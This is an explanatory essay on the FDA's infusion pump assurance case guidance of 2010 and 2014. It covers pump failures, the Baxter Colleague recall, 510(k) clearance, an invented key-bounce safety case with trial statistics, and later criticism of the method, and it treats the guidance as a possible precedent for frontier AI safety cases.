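# The FDA's 2010 infusion pump assurance case guidance as a precedent for frontier AI safety cases

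## Infusion pump failures and US device approval before 2010

In April 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also regulates medical devices, issued draft guidance asking makers of infusion pumps to submit a safety case for each new pump. A safety case is a document in which a developer argues, step by step and from evidence, that its product is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The FDA calls it an "assurance case" or "safety assurance case". The final guidance followed in December 2014. Some researchers now want developers of frontier AI (general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable existing ones) to write safety cases too, and the pump guidance is an American precedent for this. How good a precedent it is depends partly on how strong the evidence against the pumps was and how much legal force the FDA's request had, both of which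 are easy to overstate.

### How pumps fail

An infusion pump delivers drugs, nutrients or other fluids into a patient at a controlled rate. A trained user enters the rate and duration, and a mechanism such as a driven syringe or rollers squeezing a tube pushes the fluid through. Hospitals use pumps for chemotherapy, anaesthetics and painkillers, and many people with diabetes wear one for insulin. Delivering too much or too little can harm the patient. Too much morphine can stop a patient's breathing, and a pump that shuts down unnoticed can deprive a critically ill patient of the drug keeping them alive.

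The FDA's *White Paper* (2010), which launched its Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative, described how pumps failed in practice. Some failed to sound an alarm when something went wrong, and others sounded one for no reason. One pump had a software fault called key bounce, which occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two, turning a 10 into 100. Some screens left it unclear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms, and using the wrong unit can change a weight-based dose by a factor of more than two. Housings broke in routine use, batteries failed early, and there were sparks and fires.

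According to the same paper, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps from 2005 through 2009, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Fourteen were Class I, meaning the device had a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Seventy were Class II, meaning the likely harm was temporary or reversible, or the chance of serious harm was remote. US healthcare facilities had more than two million pumps in 2006, so there was very roughly one report a year for every 180 pumps.

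The best-known figure, 710 deaths, came from FDA officials on launch day, 23 April 2010, and does not appear in the white paper. Stobbe (2010), in *FDA stepping up oversight of drug pumps*, attributed it to Jeffrey Shuren, the director of the FDA's device center, who thought it was likely an underestimate. A New York Times article, *F.D.A. Steps Up Oversight of Infusion Pumps* (2010), gave the same number of deaths but 79 recalls instead of 87. The FDA's press release that day put the deaths at "more than 500". The safest wording is that the agency had received reports linking 710 deaths to pump problems. Medtech Insight's *Number To Know…710* later stated, less carefully, that pumps caused all 710 deaths. Herrero, Cano and colleagues (2025) repeated the causal claim in *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* and seem to have mistaken the 14 Class I recalls for 14 of the deaths.

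An adverse event report shows that someone connected an event with a device, but not that the device caused it. *Infusing Patients Safely* (2010), from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a nonprofit that held a summit on pumps with the FDA in October 2010, explains the limits of these reports. The FDA's database is meant to signal problems, and the people who file reports often do not know the root cause. Hospitals do not have to report near misses, so the total also undercounts problems. Pat Baird, an engineer at the pump maker Baxter, reviewed more than 1,000 records and found that even those on the most serious incidents left basic questions unanswered. Baird learned much more from reports of injuries than from reports of deaths.

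The FDA and the industry disagreed about what caused pump problems. Manufacturers blamed most of them on staff entering wrong data. The FDA concluded from the reports and recalls that many problems "appear to be related to" deficient design and engineering, and that bad design also makes user error more likely. The recalls are better evidence than the reports, because a company that recalls a pump is acting on an identified safety problem. But design was not the only cause. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans, had completed 129 root cause analyses of incidents involving pumps. Its strongest remedy, according to AAMI, was to standardize hospital procedures, which a manufacturer cannot do through a document it files before sale. Its remedies also included new or standardized equipment.

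### The Baxter Colleague

The leading case was Baxter's Colleague, a hospital pump. The FDA's *Questions and Answers About the Baxter Colleague Recall, Refund, and Replacement Action* dates the agency's efforts to correct the pump's problems to 1999. Inspectors found design defects in June 2005, and Baxter put a worldwide hold on the pump because a temperature-sensitive part of its timing circuit made some units fail. That October the government seized 7,140 Baxter pumps. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Baxter Healthcare Agrees to U.S. Court Order to Remedy Infusion Pump Defects* (2006) records the settlement that followed, a consent decree under which Baxter admitted nothing but stopped making and distributing the Colleague in the United States until it corrected the deficiencies.

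Pumps already in hospitals stayed there, and in April 2010 Baxter proposed to start its latest round of corrections in May 2012 and finish in 2013. The FDA rejected the schedule and ordered Baxter to recall and destroy every Colleague in US use, perhaps 200,000 of them. The final order of July 2010 (FDA, 2010) gave Baxter 24 months to refund or replace the pumps, so some patients could still be on a Colleague 13 years after the agency began work on its faults. The order rested on the 2006 decree, which had settled a government lawsuit. As Shapiro (2010) pointed out in *It’s Not A Section 518 Mandatory Recall, But The Baxter Infusion Pump*, the FDA did not use its ordinary power to compel a recall.

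Pump problems occurred across manufacturers and pump types, as the FDA maintained, but the most serious recalls were concentrated in the Colleague. The agency counted seven Class I recalls, the most serious kind, of this pump from 2005 through 2009. If its white paper counted recalls the same way, the Colleague accounted for half of all Class I pump recalls in that period.

### The 510(k) route

The FDA learned of most of these events after the pumps were on sale. Before sale, a pump maker typically filed a 510(k) submission to show that its device was substantially equivalent to one already legally marketed, which the FDA calls the predicate. A substantially equivalent device has the same intended use as the predicate and either the same or different technological characteristics. If they differ, they must raise no new kind of safety question, and the maker must show with data that the device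 is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA "clears" such devices and reserves the word "approval" for a more demanding route, which typically includes clinical trials and covers products such as heart defibrillators.

Because the standard is relative, old faults can carry over into new devices. Suppose a marketed pump has a keypad prone to key bounce, and its maker puts the same keypad on a new model. The two pumps are equivalent on that feature, so a reviewer who only compares them has no reason to object. The older pump may itself have entered the market through comparison with an even older one, in which case nobody might ever have had to argue that the keypad was safe.

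In practice, reviewers did more than compare a new pump with its predicate. For the most critical software, the FDA already examined a hazard analysis (a list of potential sources of harm and the measures against them), detailed requirements, design specifications and test results. The 510(k) route could in principle let a pump inherit a fault from its predicate, but that does not show how often it let a bad pump through. In the white paper, the FDA blamed design and engineering without tracing any fault to a predicate. The Colleague pump may be an example of an inherited fault. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Colleague 3 and Colleague 3 CX Volumetric* (2005) lists the triple-channel model under 510(k) number K041191, whose first two digits give the year of filing. A version of the pump therefore went through premarket review in 2004 or soon after, at least five years after the FDA had started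 working on the Colleague's problems. The filing date alone does not show that reviewers missed an inherited defect.

### What guidance can and cannot compel

The FDA admitted in the white paper that its case-by-case response to pump failures "has not been adequate". According to FDAnews' *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action* (2010), Shuren called the Initiative the agency's first action across an entire class of devices. The Initiative included a letter to every manufacturer, a public workshop, an offer to check companies' software code before submission, and the draft guidance.

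FDA guidance states the agency's current thinking on a subject. The 2014 Federal Register notice announcing the final pump guidance included the usual statement that the document "does not operate to bind FDA or the public" and that a company may take another approach that satisfies the statute and regulations. Leaving out the safety case would therefore not by itself have broken the law. But a pump maker would still have needed clearance from the reviewers whose thinking the guidance described, which is presumably why Wassyng, Singh and colleagues called the request a "(strong) recommendation".

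US law sorts devices into three classes by risk, and external infusion pumps generally fall in the middle one, class II. For class II devices, the FDA can add special controls to the general rules for all devices. These are requirements specific to a type of device, such as performance standards or particular tests. In 2010 the FDA wrote that it intended to convert its draft guidance into "a special controls guidance and regulation". Makers of new and existing pumps would then have had to follow the recommendations or a reasonable equivalent. Newspaper accounts of new "requirements" are understandable given that plan. In the 2014 notice, the FDA still described the 2010 text as a "special control draft guidance", but the final version it announced there was ordinary, non-binding guidance.

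### The safety case and its British origins

A safety case has three parts: the developer's claim about the system, the evidence for it (facts, tests and analyses), and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. British industries developed the practice. The Clinical Services Journal's *Preventing avoidable harm* (2013) traces it to the oil, nuclear and rail industries, which were responding to high-profile accidents and to changes such as the privatisation of the railways. The offshore oil regime was a response to the explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. The Cullen Inquiry into the disaster made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). In the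 nuclear industry, inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation examine safety cases under a condition of each site's licence.

Under the older checklist method, the regulator listed the measures and tests, and the company showed that it had carried them out. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, argued in *Assurance Cases and Ultra-High Confidence*, a talk on medical devices, that standards define the evidence a company must produce but leave the goals and the argument implicit. This makes it hard to tell whether the evidence meets the intent. Rushby granted that standards can work well in fields that change slowly, where they preserve past lessons, but pumps were by then gaining software quickly.

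### Weinstock and Goodenough's pump

Charles Weinstock and John Goodenough applied the assurance case method to an infusion pump at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University. The institute had started working on assurance cases in 2004 and began discussing them with the FDA in 2005 and 2006. AdvaMed, the device industry's advocacy group, later joined the discussion. In *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (2009), Weinstock and Goodenough thanked staff at the FDA and at the manufacturer Medtronic for their help.

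Weinstock and Goodenough's battery example shows what an argument adds to a test. A pump might be required to sound an alarm between 10 and 15 minutes before its battery runs out. A company can test for that, and a good test will include worn batteries, which drain faster. But passing the test doesn't show that 10 minutes is long enough for a nurse to reach the pump, or that anyone will hear the alarm on a noisy ward. Weinstock and Goodenough therefore started from the hazard, a potential source of harm to the patient. Battery exhaustion leads to under-delivery, so the case must claim that a caregiver learns of it in time. Meeting the alarm requirement helps support that claim, but the company must also show that the warning is long enough, the alarm is loud enough and the battery estimate is accurate.

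Their main example used an imaginary pump, which avoided trade secrets. They drew the case in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format from the University of York in which each claim branches into narrower claims until it reaches evidence. The top claim was that the pump is safe for use on patients. One branch below it covered unsafe programming by the caregiver, and another covered malfunction. They had limited resources, so they developed only the programming branch, down to the spacing and labelling of the keys and key bounce. For these they proposed design documents, test results and error logs as evidence. They left the malfunction branch empty, though it would have covered faults like the one in the Colleague's timing circuit.

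The error logs are weak support by the report's own standard. Weinstock and Goodenough warned reviewers that a hazard's rarity in the past is only indirect evidence that the design controls it. A pump not yet on sale also has no field record of its own.

They expected a safety case to help an FDA examiner work through the "piles of evidence" in a submission faster and more accurately. This was a forecast, since the FDA did not yet accept assurance cases as submissions. They also hoped that companies would reuse argument patterns that had already passed review, so that the examiner could concentrate on the evidence rather than the details of the argument. Reuse would save time, but it has the same weakness as the predicate device, because a gap in an accepted pattern could pass into every later case built on it.

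Weinstock and Goodenough gave cautious advice on adoption. One person at the FDA had told them that optional adoption would create a "digital divide" between companies that wrote safety cases and companies that did not. They also warned that forcing the method on the industry without its support was likely to fail. They described a plan then under discussion for specific FDA guidance and a pilot for early adopters, and they wanted trade articles and model cases to educate manufacturers. Their report came out in October 2009, and six months later the FDA addressed its draft guidance to the makers of every type of external infusion pump.

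## What the FDA's April 2010 draft asked pump makers to show

The FDA released the draft, *Total Product Life Cycle: Infusion Pump*, on 23 April 2010. In its Federal Register notice (2010), the agency said the draft was "not final" and not yet in effect, and invited comments until 26 July. It explained that it wanted more from manufacturers because root cause analyses had shown that many design problems in pumps were "foreseeable and, therefore, preventable". The FDA wanted each manufacturer to show that it had looked for such problems before selling a pump.

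*Assurance Cases for Medical Devices* (Weinstock, 2011) summarized the draft for engineers a year later. The draft's central request was that makers use a safety case to demonstrate substantial equivalence, the legal test in a 510(k) submission. The case was to cover nine areas of hazard: operational, environmental, electrical, hardware, software, mechanical, biological, chemical and use. It was also to address information security, design decisions that affect safety, and risks to health such as overdose, underdose and air embolism (an air bubble in the bloodstream). According to Weinstock, the FDA no longer wanted to rely mainly on a hazard analysis and test results. The agency kept the same nine areas in the final text of December 2014, which set out the structure of the case in detail.

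### The pumps and the top-level claim

The draft covered external pumps. In its 2014 text, the FDA listed general hospital pumps, pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers, insulin pumps, feeding pumps, and elastomeric pumps, in which a stretched balloon pushes the drug out. It also listed accessories and software for managing infusion safety. Pumps that are part of a system in class III, the highest-risk class, were outside the scope because they go through the more demanding approval route.

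The draft covered modified pumps as well as new ones. The FDA expected most changes to a pump to need a new 510(k) submission. If the older pump had never had a safety case, the maker was to write one, as FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) also explained.

The 2014 definition of the "infusion pump system" that the maker had to assess included the tubing, the drug reservoir, any network, the patient, the surroundings and the user. A keypad that worked as specified but misled nurses was therefore a fault in the system. The FDA noted that such hazards can exist even when nothing in the pump has broken.

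The top claim in the safety case is about the pump's safety. The FDA did not prescribe the wording in 2014, but it wanted the case to address the intended users and the conditions of use. A maker might claim that its pump is safe when trained nurses use it to give intravenous drugs to adults on a hospital ward. That claim would not cover a parent using the same pump at home.

A claim that a pump is safe doesn't quite fit a 510(k) submission, which compares the new pump with its predicate. The FDA connected the two by pointing out that most new pumps differ technically from their predicates, so makers already had to supply safety data, and the safety case was a way of organizing it. The FDA still asked makers for a table comparing the pump with its predicate. It did not explain what a reviewer should do with a pump that matched a poor predicate but had a weak safety case.

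### Hazards and their sources

Below the top claim, the maker had to argue that it had dealt with the causes of each hazard. The 2014 text names four system hazards:

- **Infusion delivery error:** the pump attempts to deliver the intended drug but gets the dose, volume, timing, patient or site in the body wrong.
- **Incorrect therapy:** the patient does not get the intended drug because someone selected the wrong substance.
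- **Biological or chemical contamination:** the patient or a member of staff comes into unintended contact with a substance, or has an unintended reaction to an intended one.
- **Traumatic injury:** for example burns, cuts, electric shock or air embolism.

A designer needs to know what leads to these outcomes, so the FDA grouped the situations that can cause them under eight sources, combining the draft's biological and chemical areas into one. The table gives one example from the 2014 text for each source.

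| Source | Hazard | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Air in the infusion line | Staff did not fill the tube properly with fluid before use |
| Environmental | Pump malfunction | Temperature, humidity or air pressure is too high or too low |
| Electrical | Overheating | Faulty heat sink |
| Hardware | Incorrect dose value entered | The protection against key bounce failed |
| Software | Failure to alarm | Wrong alarm thresholds |
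| Mechanical | Infusion stops | The motor fails |
| Biological and chemical | Drug loses potency | The drug sticks to the material of the device |
| Use | User bypasses dose limits | The limits do not suit the current treatment |

The draft also listed specific hazards. In a notice about the paperwork involved, the FDA (2013) counted 56 that makers were to address where they applied. The FDA (2014) confirmed in a later notice that a maker could add hazards or leave out irrelevant ones. The 2014 tables have about 60 entries, some of which appear under more than one source. Several entries match, almost word for word, a hazard analysis that Weinstock reproduced from the University of Pennsylvania, whose researchers were working with the FDA on a generic pump design. The list seems to draw heavily on that project.

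In 2014 the FDA said its tables were examples and told makers to do their own analysis. For each hazardous situation, makers were to trace the sequence of events that could cause it at every stage of use, such as loading the drug, programming the pump and running the infusion. They were also told to consult complaints, adverse event reports and recalls involving similar pumps. This advice partly addresses the weakness of comparison with a predicate, because a maker that copied an older keypad would have to consider that keypad's record.

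### A free form of argument with a minimum content

In 2014 the FDA let makers use deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative arguments. A calculation that a motor cannot turn faster than a certain speed would be deterministic, while a failure rate estimated from trials would be probabilistic. An expert's judgment that a screen is easy to read would be qualitative. Evidence could include tests, analyses, research findings and expert opinion.

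Makers could also choose how to organize the case. Weinstock showed two ways to organize the same one. In one, the maker takes each source of hazard in turn and shows that, for example, software faults cannot cause an overdose or an air embolism. In the other, the maker starts with overdose and goes through the software, environmental and other faults that might cause it. The lowest-level claims are the same either way. Under the 2014 text, makers could also reuse their existing risk management files, in any format.

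The draft was much more specific about content. For every test of a design requirement, the FDA wanted to know why the requirement mattered, how the tested unit related to the finished pump, what result would count as a pass, and how the test was done. Makers had to show that constant-rate pumps held their rate at the limits of their operating range, and to test variable-rate pumps at minimum, intermediate and maximum flow. The draft also asked for static analysis, which examines code without running it, of all the pump's software. For each known bug remaining in the product, makers had to search the rest of the code for the same mistake and explain why the bug could not cause harm. They also had to submit a study of whether representative users could operate the pump safely.

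All this was formally a recommendation, and the 2014 text explains that "should" means "suggested or recommended, but not required". Combining the FDA's list with the company's own argument still makes sense. With a list alone, a company can complete every item without explaining why the results make the pump safe, which was Rushby's objection to standards. If the company has complete freedom over the argument, it can leave out a hazard it would rather not discuss and a reviewer may not notice, but the FDA's list makes the omission easier to see.

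The argument could still turn back into a checklist, as Weinstock's 2011 example of a reusable argument pattern for a keypad shows. A maker would assert that the standard keypad argument applied and supply the listed evidence on key spacing, markings and bounce. The FDA could then review the device "without ever looking at the argument", though the argument would be available if needed. But the reviewer must still check that the pattern fits the new pump, which is much of the work a safety case is supposed to make visible.

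According to The Gray Sheet's *Final Guidance* (2014), the final text appeared to soften the draft's expectation that makers would always carry out clinical studies. The FDA now recommended a clinical investigation where simulated use could not support the safety argument, for instance because the pump's technology differed from the predicate's. The agency had to approve any such study before it began.

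### An illustration: 5 mL/h becomes 55 mL/h

The pump in this example is invented, as are its limits and timings. A nurse on an adult ward means to start a painkiller at 5 mL/h. They press the 5 key once, but it registers twice, and the pump displays 55 mL/h. If the infusion starts, the patient will receive the drug at 11 times the intended rate.

In the FDA's terms, this is an infusion delivery error. The 2014 tables list three causes that could produce the same wrong number: the protection against key bounce may fail (hardware), the key may stick (mechanical), or the nurse may press it twice (use). A maker who fixed only the electronics would address only the first cause.

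Suppose the maker adds three controls. A filter ignores a second signal from the same key if it arrives within 50 milliseconds. A hard limit, which the nurse cannot override at the bedside, stops the pump from running this drug above 20 mL/h. The pump takes the limit from its drug library, a list of drugs and permitted doses that the hospital sets up. Finally, a confirmation screen shows the rate and the time until the bag is empty. A 100 mL bag would last 20 hours at 5 mL/h and less than two hours at 55 mL/h.

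The top claim is that the pump is safe for trained nurses to use on adult wards. One branch below it narrows from infusion delivery errors to over-delivery, and then to the claim that the maker has adequately controlled overdoses caused by a repeated digit. Three narrower claims support that last claim.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One press produces one digit | Key contacts bounce for only a few milliseconds, so a 50-millisecond filter removes the extra signal | Circuit and code design; bounce measurements on new and worn keys |
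| The pump will not deliver this drug above 20 mL/h | The software checks every entered rate against the drug's hard limit and refuses to start above it | Clinical reasons for choosing 20 mL/h; code analysis; tests just below and above the limit |
| The nurse notices a wrong rate before the infusion starts | The screen displays the rate and the running time, and the pump waits for a separate key press | A study in which representative nurses program pumps and some entries contain a planted error |

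Each control misses different errors. The filter cannot catch a nurse accidentally pressing the 5 key twice, a fifth of a second apart, because the signal looks the same as a deliberate 55. The hard limit would catch that error, but not a 1 entered as 11, because 11 mL/h is below the limit. Only the confirmation screen addresses that case, and it works only if a busy nurse reads it.

The controls can also cause harm, and in 2014 the FDA asked makers to analyze what happens if a control acts too early, too late or for too long, or produces an unsafe result. If the filter's interval were too long, it would ignore a deliberate second press, and a prescribed 55 mL/h would be entered as 5 mL/h. A hard limit can delay treatment for a patient who needs a higher rate. The safety case needs claims about these hazards too.

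### What 299 trials without a failure show

Suppose the maker now tests the whole pump. In each trial a nurse enters a rate, the test equipment makes one digit register twice, and the trial counts as a failure if the pump starts delivering at the wrong rate. The maker runs 299 trials and sees no failures.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 299 trials, this is

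0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495,

which is just under 0.05. With a failure rate above 1%, a clean run would be even less likely. The maker can therefore state, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. The smallest number of trials that supports this statement is 299, because 0.99²⁹⁸ is slightly more than 0.05. The 95% describes how reliable the method is. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this particular pump's rate is below 1%.

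If one trial failed, the maker would need 473 trials in total, with no other failures, to support the same statement. Meeting a stricter target, a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. A machine could press keys that many times, but no company is likely to run a study of that size with nurses.

The FDA set no acceptable rate in the 2014 text. Suppose that staff program each of two million pumps once a day, and that a key doubles a digit once in every 1,000 programmings. Controls that missed 1% of the resulting 2,000 doubled digits would let through 20 wrong infusions a day. The maker would have to argue that a 1% miss rate is tolerable, or find stronger evidence that the rate is much lower.

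The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Software normally does the same thing each time it receives the same input in the same state, so entering the same rate 299 times on one pump may amount to little more than one test. The trials need to vary as real use does, with different drugs, rates, nurses and pumps, including pumps with worn keys.

The maker also cannot test each control separately and multiply the failure rates. Three controls that each fail less than 1% of the time would all fail at once less than one time in a million, but only if their failures were independent. If a nurse selected the wrong drug, two of the controls could fail together, because the pump would load the wrong limit and the confirmation screen might show a rate that looks normal for the drug named on it. The FDA's 2014 list of things to consider includes such common cause failures.

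Even well-designed trials leave important matters unproved. The maker ran its trials with the limit set at 20 mL/h, but a hospital pharmacist might enter 200 in the drug library. The pump would then accept 55 mL/h, and the software would be working as designed. The clean trials are not evidence of how often hospitals make that mistake. The maker would need other controls and evidence, such as a check on new library entries and a study of how pharmacists use that check.

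Staff may also get around the limit. A nurse who often treats patients needing high doses might choose a generic drug entry that has no limit. The FDA noted in 2014 that users may have to bypass limits so often that they stop paying attention to them. Trial participants have less reason to bypass limits. Weinstock and Goodenough, drawing on earlier FDA advice, warned that test users are often more capable and motivated than ordinary users, that their training may be more recent, and that the people collecting the data may help them. Each of these differences would make the confirmation screen look more effective in a trial than it is on a ward.

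### Inspection before clearance and monitoring after sale

A safety case also depends on the factory building the pump that the documents describe. The trade outlet DOTmed reported that under the 2010 initiative, the FDA might inspect manufacturing sites before a pump went on sale. The 2014 text lists factors that would make an inspection more likely, including new technology, no inspection in the past two years, problems found at a recent inspection, and a submission meant to correct failures in a pump already on the market. The inspection would be comprehensive and would cover how the company handled reports of adverse events.

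This part of the guidance had more legal force behind it than the safety case did. Inspectors check compliance with the FDA's Quality System regulation, which is binding and covers how companies design and make devices. The FDA had often found violations when it inspected pump makers after recalls and adverse event reports. It concluded that pump makers' violations were likely enough to endanger patients that the statute allowed it to withhold clearance based on inspection findings.

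After sale, the maker was to keep the safety case up to date for the life of the pump. Since before 2010, manufacturers have also been legally required to tell the FDA when they learn that their device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. They must also investigate each event. The FDA specified in 2014 that a fail-safe feature does not remove these obligations. In the illustration, if a filter failed on a real ward and the hard limit stopped the overdose, the maker might still have to report the failed filter, but it would first have to hear about the near miss from the hospital.

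## Use, revision and results of the guidance after 2010

Pump makers began submitting safety cases while the guidance was still a draft, and the FDA found the first ones inadequate. The Gray Sheet reported this in August 2010, four months after the draft came out, in *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says*.

In April 2011, Weinstock said the FDA was finding too few "stepping stones" in the submissions, meaning intermediate claims that lead from the evidence to the conclusion. In the battery example, a case without them might go straight from a passed alarm test to the claim that the maker has controlled battery exhaustion. Weinstock also called the criteria for evaluating a case "currently subjective", so companies could not know in advance how many steps a reviewer would want.

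Companies also questioned several parts of the draft in August 2010 and wanted more time to implement it, according to FDAnews' *Draft Infusion Pump Guidance Needs Work, Devicemakers Say* (2010). Yet few seem to have sent comments. That October, FDAnews' *FDA Surprised by Lack of Industry Interest in Infusion Pump Guidance* (2010) quoted an official who was surprised at how little interest companies had shown.

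According to The Gray Sheet, Republicans on the US Senate's health committee objected that the FDA was setting substantive policy through draft guidance, which put companies in a difficult position. The pump guidance is a fairly good example. The FDA had said that the draft was not in effect, but within four months it was judging the safety cases that the draft asked for. A company could follow a draft that might still change, or ignore it and risk a dispute with its reviewer.

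### The pilot

In January 2011 the FDA announced that it would evaluate safety cases as part of a wider plan to strengthen the 510(k) program. It chose infusion pumps for the first test, which FDA staff called "beta testing". The pilot covered 30 submissions filed between April 2010 and August 2012.

FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* summarizes the results. When submissions included safety cases, manufacturers took more days to answer the FDA's questions, but more pumps received clearance and fewer companies withdrew their submissions. The FDA's own review time did not change significantly, which is modest good news for the method because a long, unfamiliar document might have slowed reviewers down.

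But the FDA gave no figures with these findings and did not describe the comparison group. Clearance also does not measure how safe a pump turns out to be. The companies that filed may also have been an unusual set. The agency had expected about 31 pump submissions a year, or roughly 72 over the 28 months of the pilot. Either the pilot covered fewer than half of the submissions, or companies filed far fewer than usual. The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says* gives some support for the second explanation. In it, Richard Chapman, chief of the branch that reviewed general hospital devices, attributes the slowdown to the need to prepare safety cases. If companies with weak products or little experience held back, clearances would rise and withdrawals would fall even if the safety cases improved nothing.

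### How much work a safety case takes

US agencies must estimate the burden of the paperwork they ask for, and the FDA's estimates for safety cases were far below the industry's. The agency described the dispute in an April 2014 Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review*. It had first estimated 56 hours in 2010, one for each hazard in the draft guidance. One commenter objected that companies must reconsider each hazard at several stages of development, and the FDA doubled its estimate to 112 hours.

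Two more comments followed in 2013. One came from a commenter who had written a template for pump safety cases and informally surveyed manufacturers about the time they needed. The other gave an estimate for a team that already had experience with safety cases. The table converts the survey's person-months to hours at an assumed 160 hours each, and prices all the estimates at the FDA's rate of $65 an hour.

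| Estimate | Hours per safety case | Cost at $65 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, 2010 | 56 | $3,640 |
| FDA, revised | 112 | $7,280 |
| Experienced team | 560 | $36,400 |
| Survey average (12.83 person-months) | about 2,050 | about $133,000 |
| Survey maximum (36 person-months) | about 5,760 | about $374,000 |

The cost estimates in every row are probably too low. The FDA based its hourly rate on wages for marketing managers and lawyers, although engineers do much of the work, and it included no capital or operating costs.

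The FDA declined to raise its estimate again. It set the survey aside because the commenter had not explained the method or said how many hours made up a month. It objected to the 560 hours because they included work that the quality rules already required, such as gathering data from product development. The agency said that, in its own experience of drafting argument structures, much of the effort goes into identifying and controlling hazards, which companies must do anyway.

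The 112-hour estimate is a fair way to count paperwork, but it makes the safety case look less useful. If companies had already done the analysis, the new document would mainly organize it, and 112 hours might be about right. If writing the case made them find gaps in their reasoning, as the FDA hoped, then closing those gaps was also part of the work. The intermediate steps missing from the arguments in early cases suggest that at least some companies had to do more than reformat their files.

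### What the FDA changed in 2014

The FDA said it had incorporated most of the commenters' recommendations into the final guidance of December 2014, which also replaced pump guidance from 1993. The agency dropped the plan for special controls and relaxed its position on clinical studies, but it still requested a safety case. *Tired of Problems With Infusion Pumps* (Gaffney, 2014) still described this request as "somewhat unusual" for a 510(k) submission.

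The most useful new material was a list of recommendations that the FDA based on its experience of reviewing cases. The first was to include a separate argument that the hazard analysis is accurate and complete, which the agency called a "confidence case". For example, the maker of the invented pump with a 20 mL/h limit might prove that every listed hazard has a good control and still never have thought of a pharmacist entering 200 in the drug library. In the confidence argument, the maker would describe the techniques it used to search for hazards, the people who took part, and the complaints and recalls they studied. This cannot prove that the list of hazards is complete, but it lets a reviewer judge the search as well as the list.

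The FDA also wanted makers to justify their acceptance criteria, such as the 1% target in the invented pump's trials. It recommended a traceability analysis, which links every hazardous situation to at least one control and shows that the maker has tested each control in the final design. Traceability is easy to check, but it covers only hazards the maker has already identified, which is why the confidence argument matters.

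The FDA said that its reviewers were using data from pumps on the market to check the arguments in safety cases, and it suggested that companies do the same. For example, if a maker claims that a filter stops key bounce, reports of bounce in an older pump with the same filter are a good reason to doubt the claim. The FDA also advised makers to meet with it early, to write separate arguments for areas such as software and human factors if the pump was complex, and to add an executive summary if they used their own format.

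These changes only partly dealt with the subjectivity Weinstock had complained about. The FDA now asked companies to defend their thresholds but set no general threshold itself. *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (Chapman, 2015), presented that May to a group working on software certification, quotes the guidance as stating that the amount and type of evidence required "varies" with the pump and its intended use. That is sensible because the guidance covers both balloon pumps and networked hospital pumps, but a company may have to learn from its reviewer how much evidence is enough.

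### The industry's guide and the people who write the cases

Manufacturers wanted more practical help than the guidance gave them. *Assurance Cases* (Eubanks and Masters, 2011) described a template from the industry group AdvaMed and a guide planned by an AAMI working group. FDA staff worked on argument structures for both AAMI's technical reports and the FDA's final guidance. The 2019 edition of AAMI's guide, TIR38, is titled *Medical Device Safety Assurance Case Guidance* and is not limited to pumps.

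The Johner Institute, a consultancy, recommends in *Safety Assurance Cases* that companies start from the hazards and claim that each is under control or that its source is gone. It also recommends keeping a library of arguments and checklists, so that companies don't repeat work or forget an argument. Weinstock and Goodenough had hoped for this kind of reuse across the industry, but Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, found very few reports of anyone reusing argument patterns, particularly between organizations. They attributed this mainly to how few people publish their experiences.

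The FDA's rules protecting trade secrets and confidential commercial information apply to a pump's safety case as they do to the rest of its 510(k) submission. Outsiders therefore generally cannot compare the cases that passed review with those that failed, and companies cannot learn from each other's mistakes.

In MedTech Spectrum's *From Infusion Pumps to Algorithms*, an engineer recalls having to build a pump's safety case for an FDA submission in 2017. The team already had design documents, risk files and test reports, and the engineer could not see what a safety case would add. The engineer later grew to value the method and now recommends the same mindset for clinical AI. This is one person's opinion, but the initial doubt is probably common among people who first encounter a safety case as one more document to file.

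Researchers have also studied the use of safety cases beyond pumps. *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2015), written for NASA, described 12 uses of safety cases in a range of fields. Rinehart's 2017 work collected seven claims about their benefits, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and offer an efficient route to certification. Habli and colleagues pointed out that this work relies on published literature and interviews. Practitioners are often positive about safety cases, but those who have worked on one for months are not neutral judges of its value.

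### Bias and review

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases can do harm even if they cost nothing. A main worry is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team assigned to argue that a pump is safe has a reason to look for tests the pump will pass. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists the same bias among the main criticisms of the method, along with a lack of guidance on building an effective argument.

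Habli and colleagues work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, and they consider this objection credible. They reject some others, such as the complaint that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. The FDA had advised makers to write the case while designing the pump, when changes are cheaper.

NASA's *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* discusses several ways to reduce the bias. The FDA's practice of checking arguments against data from pumps in use is a good one, because the maker does not control all of that data. The confidence argument is a weaker safeguard, since the same company writes it and has the same reasons to judge its own search thorough. Submitting only test results may not avoid bias either, since a company can choose favorable tests, and a reviewer may find this harder to notice without an argument.

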